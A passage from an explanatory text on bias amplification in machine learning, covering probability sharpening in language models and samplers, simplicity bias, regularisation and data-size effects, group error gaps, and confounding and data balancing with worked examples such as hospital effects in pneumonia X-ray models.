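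In their mathematical model, the rater's reward includes α times the log probability of the answer under the original model. Training maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the original model. Among equally good answers, the best solution raises the original probabilities to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α and β were equal, γ would be 2, and a 67/33 split would become 80/20 before any change in the decoding temperature. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the original model they used, from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. These estimates support the claim that raters prefer typical text, but other parts of training may also sharpen the probabilities.

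Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked gpt-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. At temperature 1, it chose the first option in all 200 attempts. For another model, OLMo-2, they measured how far its choices were from several requested distributions, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. The original model was not a reliable sampler either, with a distance of 0.236, and the distance rose at each of the three stages of later training, to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442.

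Sharpening can't account for every such error. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small chat model to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Lowering the temperature would raise that probability, and raising the temperature could reduce it only to 50%. In both studies the prompt stated the desired distribution, so the errors are failures to follow an instruction. They show that sampling at temperature 1 doesn't reliably give the right split, but they don't measure amplification relative to training data.

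### How the sampler changes who appears in a story

Diffusion models start with noise or blanks and fill in the result over several steps, so sampling from them involves more choices than setting a temperature. Roos and colleagues found that increasing the number of steps in Stable Diffusion raised the share of generated lawyers who matched the gender stereotype from 94.9% to 98.7%. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) studies the corresponding effect in diffusion language models.

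These models begin with a row of blanks. At each step, the sampler draws a candidate token for every blank, keeps some and discards the rest. The default rule in LLaDA, one of the two main models in the study, keeps the candidates with the highest probabilities. If "he" has a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, the sampler is more likely to discard a drawn "she" than a drawn "he", and a later draw may then replace "she" with "he". Che and colleagues call this "peeking", because the decision to keep a position depends on the word drawn there.

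If the surrounding text doesn't affect the probabilities at a position, using the drawn words to choose positions provably multiplies the odds of the likelier word there by at least one. The estimated factor for LLaDA is 2.3, enough to reduce a 40% option to 22%. The factor is exactly one when the rule for choosing positions doesn't use the drawn words.

The main experiment, run at a temperature of 0.5, used three prompts for each of 60 occupations and 20 stories per prompt for each sampling rule. Before the model filled in any words, the researchers recorded its probability that the main character's first pronoun would be female. In a separate check, these probabilities closely matched the results of slow, exact sampling. The researchers then compared the log odds of a female character in the stories with the model's log odds. A slope of 1 means the sampler preserves the model's odds, and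 a slope of 2 means it squares them.

| Sampling rule | Slope, LLaDA | Slope, Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 2.17 | 3.48 |
| Peeking | 1.80 | 2.97 |
| Most confident positions first, without peeking | 1.53 | 2.33 |
| Random order | 1.49 | 2.16 |
| Pronoun drawn first | 1.04 | 1.05 |

Stopping the sampler from peeking removes only about a third of the slope's excess over 1 in each model. The low temperature is one reason for the rest. At temperature 1, with one token filled in per step, the slopes without peeking were 1.01 and 1.11. But the text at that temperature was often poor, with stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters in many of the stories.

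Exaggerating a majority doesn't explain the study's most striking example. LLaDA gave a 66% probability to a female manager, but only 21% of the stories had one, whereas exaggeration would have produced a share above 66%. Che and colleagues traced a general shift toward men to the order of writing. Filling in the positions where the model was most confident first produced surrounding text that made a male pronoun more likely. To test this, they took half-written stories and completed them all in random order. The main character was a man in 69% of the stories begun in confidence order and 49% of those begun in random order. These figures cover only occupations for which the model's initial probabilities were nearly even.

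Faster generation strengthened the shift. For the same kind of occupation, the male share under LLaDA's default rule rose from 55% with one token per step to 80% with four. The manager is still an extreme case, because the line fitted to all the occupations would turn a 66% probability into about 60%, not 21%.

To correct this, Che and colleagues draw the pronoun from the model's initial probabilities, insert it and let the usual sampler write the rest. This brought both slopes close to 1 and produced more fluent stories than the default did. The method preserves whatever bias the model has, so the researchers also tested drawing male and female pronouns equally often, which brought the overall split within 1.4 percentage points of even.

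## How learning adds to amplification

The classifier in the worked example used the exact probabilities and amplified bias only where the evidence in the picture was weak. A real model has to learn what cooking looks like from a limited number of examples, and until it does, the person's gender may be the best evidence available. The amount of data, the size of the model and the length of training can therefore all change how much the model amplifies bias.

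### A controlled test with inverted images

Hall and colleagues varied these factors one at a time, using images in which they had created the bias themselves. The images came from Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). To get a yes-or-no label, they called a random half of the classes positive. They averaged most results over 20 such choices.

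The attribute was whether an image had inverted colours, like a photographic negative. The researchers inverted each positive image with probability 1/2 − ε and each negative image with probability 1/2 + ε. Inversion has nothing to do with what an image shows, so ε alone sets the bias. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the normal images and 20% of the inverted ones are positive, the same split as in the worked example. Inversion is also easy to recognise. A network trained to detect it correctly classified 100% of Fashion MNIST images and 96% of CIFAR-100 images.

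The models were residual networks, a standard kind of image classifier, with 18 layers for Fashion MNIST and 110 for CIFAR-100. Hall and colleagues measured amplification with the attribute-to-label score. In this design the score can't exceed 1/2 − ε, the value for a network that classifies every normal image as positive and every inverted image as negative.

At ε = 0 they found no amplification, but on balanced data this score averages about zero whatever the model predicts. At intermediate values the networks amplified the bias in both datasets, and the score generally rose with ε until the bias was nearly complete. At ε = 1/2, inversion determines the label, so the bias cannot be amplified. The score was zero for Fashion MNIST and negative for CIFAR-100, probably because the network failed to recognise some of the inverted images.

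### Model size and weight decay

Hall and colleagues then changed the capacity of the CIFAR-100 network by varying its depth from 8 to 110 layers, its width from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and its weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and a stronger penalty limits what the network can learn.

In all three experiments, amplification was high in the most limited networks, lowest at an intermediate capacity, and higher again beyond that. The researchers suggest that a very limited network relies on inversion because it can't extract the features that distinguish the classes. They suggest that a large network can recognise both the contents and the inversion, and that combining them makes its predictions more confident, which reduces its error on the training images.

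To see whether amplification was linked to confidence, they measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Amplification rose with overconfidence among the larger networks but fell as overconfidence rose among the smaller ones. Overconfidence may therefore contribute to amplification in large networks, but it can't explain the whole V.

The most accurate network amplified bias more than some less accurate ones. Accuracy kept improving with depth and width over the whole range, past the point where amplification was lowest. The best weight decay for accuracy was 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052, almost three times as strong. A developer who tunes only for accuracy may therefore leave some avoidable amplification in place.

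### The amount of data and the length of training

Hall and colleagues tested the effect of training set size by training networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training images. They made more passes over the smaller sets so that every network received the same number of updates. Accuracy rose steadily with more data, but amplification was highest at an intermediate size and fell as the set became smaller or larger.

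Amplification falls at the larger training set sizes because more examples help a network to recognise the classes. For very small sets, the researchers suspect that the network learned accidental patterns and missed the real association between label and group. These networks also made more ordinary mistakes, which weaken associations, so their low amplification is a side effect of poor accuracy.

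Training time had a much clearer effect. Hall and colleagues followed 50 networks through 500 passes over the data at ε = 0.3. Amplification was strongest near the start and declined as accuracy improved. It rose slightly whenever they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and rose again near the end of training.

They also tracked accuracy separately for each combination of label and group. The networks soon did well on the common combinations, normal positive images and inverted negative images. On the rare combinations, accuracy began very low and improved slowly. A network that used inversion alone would be right for 80% of all images and wrong for every image in a rare combination. To do better than 80%, it has to learn what the images show.

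### Which is easier to see, the label or the group?

Hall and colleagues suspected that the networks amplified the bias early in training because inversion was easier to recognise than the classes. They tested this by swapping the two, so that the label was whether the image was inverted and the group depended on what the image showed. The networks then reduced the bias early in training, but most of this reduction disappeared later, when the networks had also begun to use the images' contents.

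A further experiment changed how visible the group was without changing its correlation with the label. Each example blended two CIFAR-10 photographs, one showing the label and the other showing the group:

blended image = η × group picture + (1 − η) × label picture

For instance, the label picture might be an airplane, and the group picture a bird showing through it. At η = 0 only the airplane is visible, and at η = 1 only the bird. The networks reduced the bias when η was low. The score began to climb once η passed 0.5 and the group picture became the more visible one, and it became positive at larger values of η.

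This is the study's best evidence that ease of recognition matters, because the visibility changed while the bias in the data stayed the same. In ordinary photographs, developers have little control over whether a person's gender is easier to recognise than the activity. Measuring the difference may also require training a model to predict gender, which developers may want to avoid.

The score counts only hard predictions, so the experiments don't show how much of the amplification came from the networks' probabilities and how much from choosing the most likely label. Choosing the most likely label could matter most in small or briefly trained networks, which extract little evidence about the label. The experiments also used only tiny images, with two labels and two artificial groups.

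### Why networks learn easy cues first

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn easy patterns before hard ones. A well-known test pairs pictures so that every example shows either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either picture is enough to identify the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Shah and colleagues (2020) trained many networks on these pairs and found that the predictions depended entirely on the digit. Replacing the vehicle made no difference, even in larger networks. But the 2026 paper also found that the most important components of trained networks, examined on their own, did respond to the vehicles. A network can therefore learn something about a harder cue even if an easier one determines its predictions.

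*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when this happens. A spurious feature is one that is correlated with the label but isn't real evidence for it, while a core feature is real evidence. In a simplified model of a neural network, the spurious feature is learned faster at the start of training if

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α is how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. If α is 80%, as at ε = 0.3, the spurious feature has to be about 1.7 times as strong as the core feature, and it has to be stronger still if its correlation with the label is weaker.

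This order of learning also appears in language models. *Position* (2026), an article on the science of training, describes language models that first match the frequencies of single words and then learn which words follow each other. It also warns that "simple" may be the wrong description, since networks may just learn the most frequent patterns first, and those may also be the simple ones.

The amount of data affects which cue a network ends up using. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has a fixed part, which specifies the rule, and a part that grows with the number of examples *N*, because every imperfect prediction needs correcting:

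total cost = cost of the rule + N × cost of corrections per example

Suppose an easy rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and a harder but more accurate one takes 10,000. If the harder rule saves 0.3 bits per example, it gives the shorter total description only after 9,000 / 0.3 = 30,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that carried three cues: the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark. They estimated the costs and predicted how many examples it would take for a network to switch from one cue to another. The predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data doesn't always make a model use better evidence. It moved networks from colour to shape, the reliable cue, in one version of the task, but in another it moved them from shape to the watermarks, which were complicated but more predictive in the training set.

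### How a penalty on weights favours the easy cue

Mathematical results for linear regression, in which the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, help explain the effect of weight decay. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give the example of a boat (the core feature) on a blue background (the spurious one). They measured reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object and checking whether the output still varied with the original label. If there is just one core feature, with a variance and true weight of 1, and one spurious feature, their formula becomes

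reliance = τc² / [(1 + τ)(v + τ) − c²]

where *v* is the variance of the spurious feature and *c* is its covariance with the core feature. The symbol τ is the effective strength of the penalty, which is greater when there are fewer examples.

With no penalty and enough data, τ and the reliance are both zero, because the background adds nothing once the model uses the boat. Adding a penalty raises the reliance, because the penalty is smaller when the weight is divided between the two features. A very strong penalty shrinks every weight, so the reliance falls again. Bombari and Mondelli treat a spurious feature as easier when its variance is concentrated in a few strong patterns. If τ is 0.5 and the two features have a correlation of 0.5, increasing *v* from 1 to 4 raises the reliance from 0.063 to 0.087.

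They proved that, with enough data and under certain conditions on the features, the penalty that gives the lowest test error lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature still rises with the penalty. A somewhat weaker penalty would therefore reduce both reliance and accuracy. In Hall and colleagues' networks, by contrast, a stronger penalty than the most accurate one reduced amplification. In both cases, the most accurate penalty is not the best one for bias. The two results concern different quantities, however, since a model can rely on a spurious feature without exaggerating that feature's association with the label.

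Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem in large models. Bombari and Mondelli showed that a simplified network with many more parameters (adjustable numbers) than examples behaves like linear regression with a penalty, even when the developer sets no penalty.

### Many weak features

A model can also go wrong by giving too much weight to many weak features. Leino and colleagues studied this in simulated data with two equally common labels, where the best classifier would not over-predict either label. Each label had one strong feature pointing toward it, but all the weak features pointed toward label 1. Weak features differed between the labels by as much on average as strong ones, but varied more from case to case.

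The best weight for feature *j* in these data is

w_j = (mean with label 1 − mean with label 0) / variance

so a feature with a variance of 10 should get a tenth of the weight of one with a variance of 1. Models usually learn their weights by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each reduce the error. If all the weights start at zero and the labels are equally common, the first change is proportional to the difference in means and ignores the variance. Weak features therefore begin with as much weight as strong ones, and later training has to reduce it.

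In the simulations, this excess weight and the over-prediction of label 1 both shrank as the number of training examples grew. Over-prediction increased with the number of weak features. With 1,000 weak features, each with a variance of 3, the model over-predicted label 1 by 24.1 percentage points and was right 74.9% of the time.

Equal weights for strong and weak features would produce almost exactly these figures. In cases with label 1, the weak features add up to a large signal, and the model classifies nearly all of these cases correctly. In cases with label 0, the weak features add up to random noise that outweighs the strong features. Unless the model has adjusted its cut-off to compensate, it predicts label 1 for about half of these cases. The result is a 25-point excess of label 1 predictions and an accuracy of 75%.

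Amplification depends on the training method as well as the data. Models trained by gradient descent consistently over-predicted label 1, whichever measure of error they minimised. Similar linear models trained by other methods did so less, and one hardly did so at all.

Leino and colleagues tested the explanation on real data by removing the influence of weak features after training. A network that classified celebrities in photographs as "attractive" or not over-predicted the "attractive" label by 7.7 points. Removing the weak features' influence cut the excess to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a medical dataset, prostate, the excess fell from 47.3 points to 10.0 and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%. But on another, colon, the excess fell only from 23.1 points to 22.6, so weak features can't explain every case.

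These figures measure over-prediction of a label in the whole dataset, and Leino and colleagues did not compare groups such as women and men. But the same process could widen a gap between groups. In the cooking photographs, a model that gives too much weight to hairstyles, clothes and jewellery will label too many women as cooking.

### When one group is harder to learn

Some researchers use "bias amplification" for a growing gap in error rates. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, asked whether training on two groups together makes a model favour the one that is easier to learn. They compared the gap in accuracy between two models, each trained on one group, with the gap for a single model trained on both:

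amplification factor = gap for the joint model / gap for the separate models

If error rates differ by 4 percentage points with the separate models and by 6 with the joint model, the factor is 1.5. Because the factor compares error rates, it can rise without any amplification of the association between label and attribute, and that association can be amplified without the factor rising.

Bell and Sagun built tasks from CIFAR-100 with equal-sized groups and no association between group and label. In one task, the easy group consisted of flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group of medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The model had to separate the two classes within each group, using the same pair of labels for both groups. Across 30 such tasks, ResNet-18 had an amplification factor of 1.19 ± 0.12. LeNet, an older and much smaller network, had a factor of 0.84 ± 0.04, so it reduced the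 gap between groups. But the simpler models were also inaccurate overall, which left little room for a gap.

The factor for ResNet-18 peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then settled slightly above 1. It was close to 1 in wider versions of the network. Weight decay had almost no effect, unlike in Hall and colleagues' experiments.

Bell and Sagun found a similar pattern in photographs of people. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from FairFace, a dataset of faces that annotators labelled by perceived race, after equalising the size and age distribution of each group. Training on all groups together, rather than on each separately, worsened accuracy for faces annotated as black relative to all but one of the other groups. For faces annotated as white, the accuracy gaps were smaller than with separate training.

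### A theory of the gap between groups

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, developed a mathematical account of these results. They used the same ratio, with average squared error in place of accuracy. Their model is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For a person in group *s* with features *x*, the true outcome is

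y = x · w_s + noise with variance σ_s²

The groups can differ in their true weights w_s, how much their features vary, and the amount of noise. To represent model size, the researchers turned the *d* features into *m* random combinations and then fitted one parameter to each. They derived the expected error for each group when *d*, *m* and the number of examples *n* are all large, and their simulations closely matched the formulas.

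The theory reproduces Bell and Sagun's main finding that the ratio can exceed 1 even with groups of equal size and no spurious correlation. The ratio also depends strongly on the number of parameters per example, *m/n*. When *m* is about equal to the number of examples a model is trained on, the model can only just fit them all, including their noise, and its errors on new cases can become very large. The joint model reaches this point at *m/n* = 1, and each separate model, which has half the examples, reaches it at *m/n* = 0.5.

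With very few parameters, the ratio is close to 1. When there are more features than examples, the ratio falls below 1 near m/n = 0.5, because the separate models have a large gap there. It peaks near m/n = 1, where the joint model has a large gap, and then stays above 1 however large the model becomes.

When group 1 varies mainly in a few features and group 2 varies in many, the formulas simplify to a ratio of c / |c − 1|, where *c* is the noise in group 2 divided by the noise in group 1. The table applies the formulas to a dataset with five times as many examples as features, where group 1 has a noise variance of 1.

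| Noise in group 2 | Separate models: error for group 1 | Separate models: error for group 2 | Joint model: error for group 1 | Joint model: error for group 2 | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | Infinite |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.25 |

In every row, joint training removes the error for group 1 and leaves the error for group 2 unchanged. The ratio can therefore exceed 1 even though neither group is worse off. It can also be very large because the separate models do equally well. The errors for each group are more informative than the ratio alone.

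Training time has a different effect in the theory than in the experiments. Subramonian and colleagues represented longer training by a weaker penalty. When there were more parameters than examples, the ratio rose with training and then levelled off, without the later decline that Bell and Sagun observed. When there were fewer, it was generally below 1.

Joint training can also help the disadvantaged group. Subramonian and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green at random. They trained small neural networks to classify whether each digit was below 5, after giving the wrong label to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate model for each colour, the error rates differed noticeably because the green model learned from worse labels. A joint model trained on both colours had a much smaller gap, since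 what it learned from the red digits also applied to the green ones.

The theory assumes roughly normally distributed features and a network without the nonlinear steps that let real networks learn complex patterns. It can show that a mechanism is possible, but it cannot predict how large the effect will be in a modern image or language model.

### Tests on larger models

More recent studies cover much larger models but measure other things. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images with text and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured accuracy for the worst-performing combination of label and attributes, such as blond men in a test of hair colour. In another test, UrbanCars, the models had to identify a car's type when both the background and a nearby object could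 mislead them.

Larger models tended to do better on hair colour, with a rank correlation of 0.48 between size and worst-group accuracy, but on UrbanCars the correlation was only 0.05. Many of these models also differed in their training data, so the researchers made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image-processing network changed. The larger model's worst-group accuracy was lower by an average of 0.6 percentage points for hair colour and 4.2 points for UrbanCars, although the UrbanCars results were almost evenly divided between gains and losses.

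Training data made a more consistent difference. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. These results suggest that making a model larger does not reliably stop it from using misleading cues. They can't confirm the V-shape, because Sarridis and colleagues did not compare the models' predictions with the associations in their training data.

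*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed one language model through three stages of training after its initial training on text. The stages taught it to follow instructions, to give preferred answers and to solve problems with checkable solutions. After each successive stage, the odds that it assumed a worker was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the original model. An original probability of 50% would have risen to 70%, 73% and 76%.

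For all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model treated the worker as a woman more often than United States workforce statistics would predict, and the difference grew with each stage of training. Later training can change a model's associations substantially. But the baseline was the workforce rather than the training text, and the odds describe a general shift toward women, not a stronger link between gender and particular occupations.

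## How labels and attributes become confounded

Hall and colleagues deliberately correlated colour inversion with the label. In ordinary datasets, such correlations come from how the world works or how people collected the data, and some involve features that nobody recorded.

### Confounding in statistics and in machine learning

In statistics, confounding is a problem in estimating the effect of one thing on another. Suppose patients who take a drug recover less often than patients who don't, but doctors give the drug mainly to the severely ill. Severity is then a common cause of treatment and recovery:

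drug ← severity → recovery

The comparison mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of being very ill. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, state the formal condition for avoiding this. Write *A* for the treatment a patient received and Y_a for the outcome the patient would have had under treatment *a*. There is no confounding, given a set of background variables *S*, if

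Y_a is independent of A, given S

If *S* is severity, this means that among equally ill patients, those who took the drug and those who didn't would have done equally well under the same treatment. VanderWeele and Shpitser define a confounder as a pre-treatment variable that belongs to some set *S* that meets this condition but would no longer meet it if any of its variables were dropped. They reject the older definition, a variable associated with both treatment and outcome, because adjusting for some such variables creates bias instead of removing it.

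Machine-learning researchers use the word "confounding" more loosely. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) describes confounding factors as predictive in the training data but not causally related to the task. A classifier can benefit from any association in its training data, whatever produced it, because it predicts labels and doesn't estimate causal effects.

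Causal statistics also has its own meaning for "bias amplification". Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, uses the term for adjustments that make confounding worse. Suppose nobody recorded severity, but the records show that some doctors prescribe the drug more readily than others, for reasons unrelated to recovery:

doctor's habit → drug ← severity → recovery

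Comparing only patients whose doctors have the same habit removes a harmless source of variation in treatment. Severity then accounts for more of the variation that remains. In a linear model with every variable scaled to a variance of 1, Pearl shows that

bias after adjusting = bias before adjusting / (1 − c²)

where *c* is the effect of the doctor's habit on treatment. If *c* is 0.6, adjusting increases the bias by 56%. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) explains that adjusting for a real confounder can also backfire if it has little influence on the outcome and other confounders remain unmeasured. In all these cases the bias is an error in an estimated effect, not an association in a model's predictions.

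### Where the links come from

*Causality matters in medical imaging* recommends causal diagrams because they force researchers to state their assumptions about how the data came about. Three simple diagrams cover most of the links that a classifier can exploit. In these diagrams, a double arrow means that two variables are associated, whatever the reason.

| Source | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
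| Common cause | label ← cause → attribute | Frail patients are more likely to have pneumonia and to need a portable X-ray machine |
| Selection | label → entry into the dataset ← attribute | A picture editor prefers photographs of women cooking |
| Unlabelled feature | label ↔ feature ↔ attribute | Children appear more often with cooking and more often with women |

An attribute can also influence the label directly, as when social expectations lead more women than men to cook.

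Selection can create a link between a label and an attribute that doesn't exist outside the dataset. Imagine an archive with 100 photographs each of women cooking, women doing other things, men cooking and men doing other things. An editor picks 60 of the cooking women and 30 from each of the other groups. In the new dataset, 67% of the women are cooking but only 50% of the men, although gender and cooking were unrelated in the archive. Some uneven selections don't create a link. If the editor had picked only 15 of the men doing other things, 67% of both the women and the men would have been cooking.

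An unlabelled feature can mislead a model even when the label and the attribute are unrelated in the data.

### The child in the kitchen

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on balanced sets of photographs still amplified bias, and proposed confounding as the explanation. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a model may treat a child as evidence of cooking. Since children also appear more often with women, the model will label too many women as cooking.

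In an invented example, a dataset contains photographs of 200 women and 200 men, and half of each group are cooking. Some photographs also include a child, but nobody has labelled the children.

| | Photographs | With a child | Without a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Other women | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Other men | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Suppose a model's only input is whether a photograph shows a child. Of the 170 photographs with a child, 120 show cooking, so the best estimate of the probability of cooking is 71%. Of the 230 without one, 80 show cooking, which gives 35%. With a threshold of one half, the model predicts cooking whenever a child is present, so it predicts cooking for 120 of the 200 women and 50 of the 200 men.

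A second model's inputs are the person's gender and whether a child is present. Its probabilities are 67% for a woman with a child, 25% for a woman without one, 80% for a man with a child and 40% for a man without one.

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually cooking | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Child only, average probability | 56% | 44% | 12.5 points |
| Child only, hard predictions | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
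| Child and gender, average probability | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Child and gender, hard predictions | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

In the model whose only input is the child, confounding alone produces a gap of 12.5 points, because the child is a partial proxy for gender. The model's probabilities are right on average over the whole dataset, but too high for women and too low for men. Choosing the more likely answer adds the other 22.5 points.

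Adding gender corrects the probabilities within each group, so the gap between the averages disappears. None of the four probabilities crosses one half, however, so the hard predictions do not change. The whole 35-point gap now comes from converting probabilities into hard predictions. Hiding gender from the model to make it fairer would therefore make its probabilities less accurate without changing its hard predictions.

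The hard choice still depends on the link between children and gender. If a child appeared with 60% of the people cooking and 25% of the others, regardless of their gender, both models would predict cooking for 42.5% of women and 42.5% of men. The gap would also vanish if the model could recognise cooking itself, since the child would then add no information. The unlabelled feature can be less conspicuous than a child. Tokas and colleagues introduced a bias into balanced photographs by changing a single pixel.

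### When balancing the data works

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, used causal diagrams to work out when balancing removes an unwanted dependence. They studied joint balancing, which makes the label and the attribute independent by giving each example the weight

weight = P(y) · P(a) / P(y, a)

In the earlier dataset, 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men are cooking. Giving each cooking woman a weight of 0.75 and each cooking man a weight of 1.5 makes each group of cooks count as 45 people. Developers can get a similar result by discarding or duplicating examples.

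Balancing only the labels can skew an attribute that was evenly split. Suppose a dataset has 300 photographs, half of which show women. Women appear in all 75 photographs of cooking and in 75 of the other 225. If a developer balances the labels by keeping all 75 cooking photographs and a random 75 of the others, women will appear in about 100 of the remaining 150, or two thirds.

To state their conditions, Schrouff and colleagues divide the information in an example into three kinds. Core evidence has causal links with the label but not with the attribute, such as a hand stirring a pan. Attribute evidence has causal links only with the attribute, such as a hairstyle, and mixed evidence has links with both. Joint balancing works if two things are true of the original data:

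- Among people with the same attribute, the attribute evidence and mixed evidence carry no information about the label or the core evidence.
- Among people with the same label, the core evidence is unrelated to the attribute.

The best model for the balanced data then uses only the core evidence. Its average error stays the same however strongly the label and attribute are correlated in new data, and no other model does better. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They also describe the best possible model, which training may not find even on balanced data.

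The child example breaks the first condition. Among women, a child appears with 80% of those cooking and 40% of those not cooking, so the presence of a child still helps predict the label once gender is known.

Schrouff and colleagues tested several cases. In one set of tasks, a network classified handwritten digits as low or high while red or blue noise covered the top of each image. In another, a language model predicted whether readers would rate a product review as helpful, and the researchers marked each group of reviews by altering common words such as "the". They tested every model on data in which the label and the attribute were unrelated. The last column gives the accuracy for the worst combination of label and attribute.

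| Training data | Accuracy | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour correlated with the label | 72% | 38% |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 88% | 84% |
| Digits, jointly balanced, with a second misleading cue | 65% | 56% |
| Digits, jointly balanced, colour set by label and attribute together | 67% | 0% |
| Reviews, only the labels balanced | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 58% | 40% |

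Balancing worked well when colour was the only problem. It failed when the network had another cue, a green cross whose position was also correlated with the label. The cross plays the same role as the child.

The result of 0% came from noise whose colour depended on both the label and the attribute. In the training images, the noise was one colour if either was 1 and the other colour only if both were 0. The second colour therefore appeared only with a label of 0, even in perfectly balanced data. The network probably learned this rule and failed on every test image in which that colour appeared with a label of 1.

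The reviews break the second condition because the text influences the label, whereas in a photograph the activity determines what the camera records. If one group of reviews gets extra votes regardless of quality, a review from the other group must be better written to earn the same rating. Selecting equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews from both groups therefore creates a difference in quality between them. So balancing can add a link that wasn't in the diagram, which deleting an arrow would not do. Joint balancing also lowered accuracy on data like the training data, from 66% with only the labels balanced to 57%.

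The cause of a failure is harder to identify in real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men were blond. Joint balancing raised accuracy for the worst combination from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Further tests suggested another confounder, but the researchers did not identify it.

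### Pneumonia and the hospital

Medical images provide some of the clearest examples of confounding outside the laboratory. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. The hospital is the attribute confounded with the pneumonia label.

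The study measures performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test images from these two hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from NIH, so the rule ranked them correctly using only the hospital.

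A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined test images. When each hospital was tested separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It scored 0.815 at Indiana, which had supplied no training images.

The network could easily have learned where an image came from. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. It could use the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

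Zech and colleagues built five training sets to test whether the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals caused the network to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
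|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks scored better on new images from the same hospitals as the rates became more unequal. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital to make predictions, because nothing else in the design changed. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap. All these scores measure how well the networks ranked patients, so they show reliance on a confounder but not whether the networks exaggerated the difference between hospitals.

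Labels and attributes can be confounded even in data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively.

### Hip fractures and matched test sets

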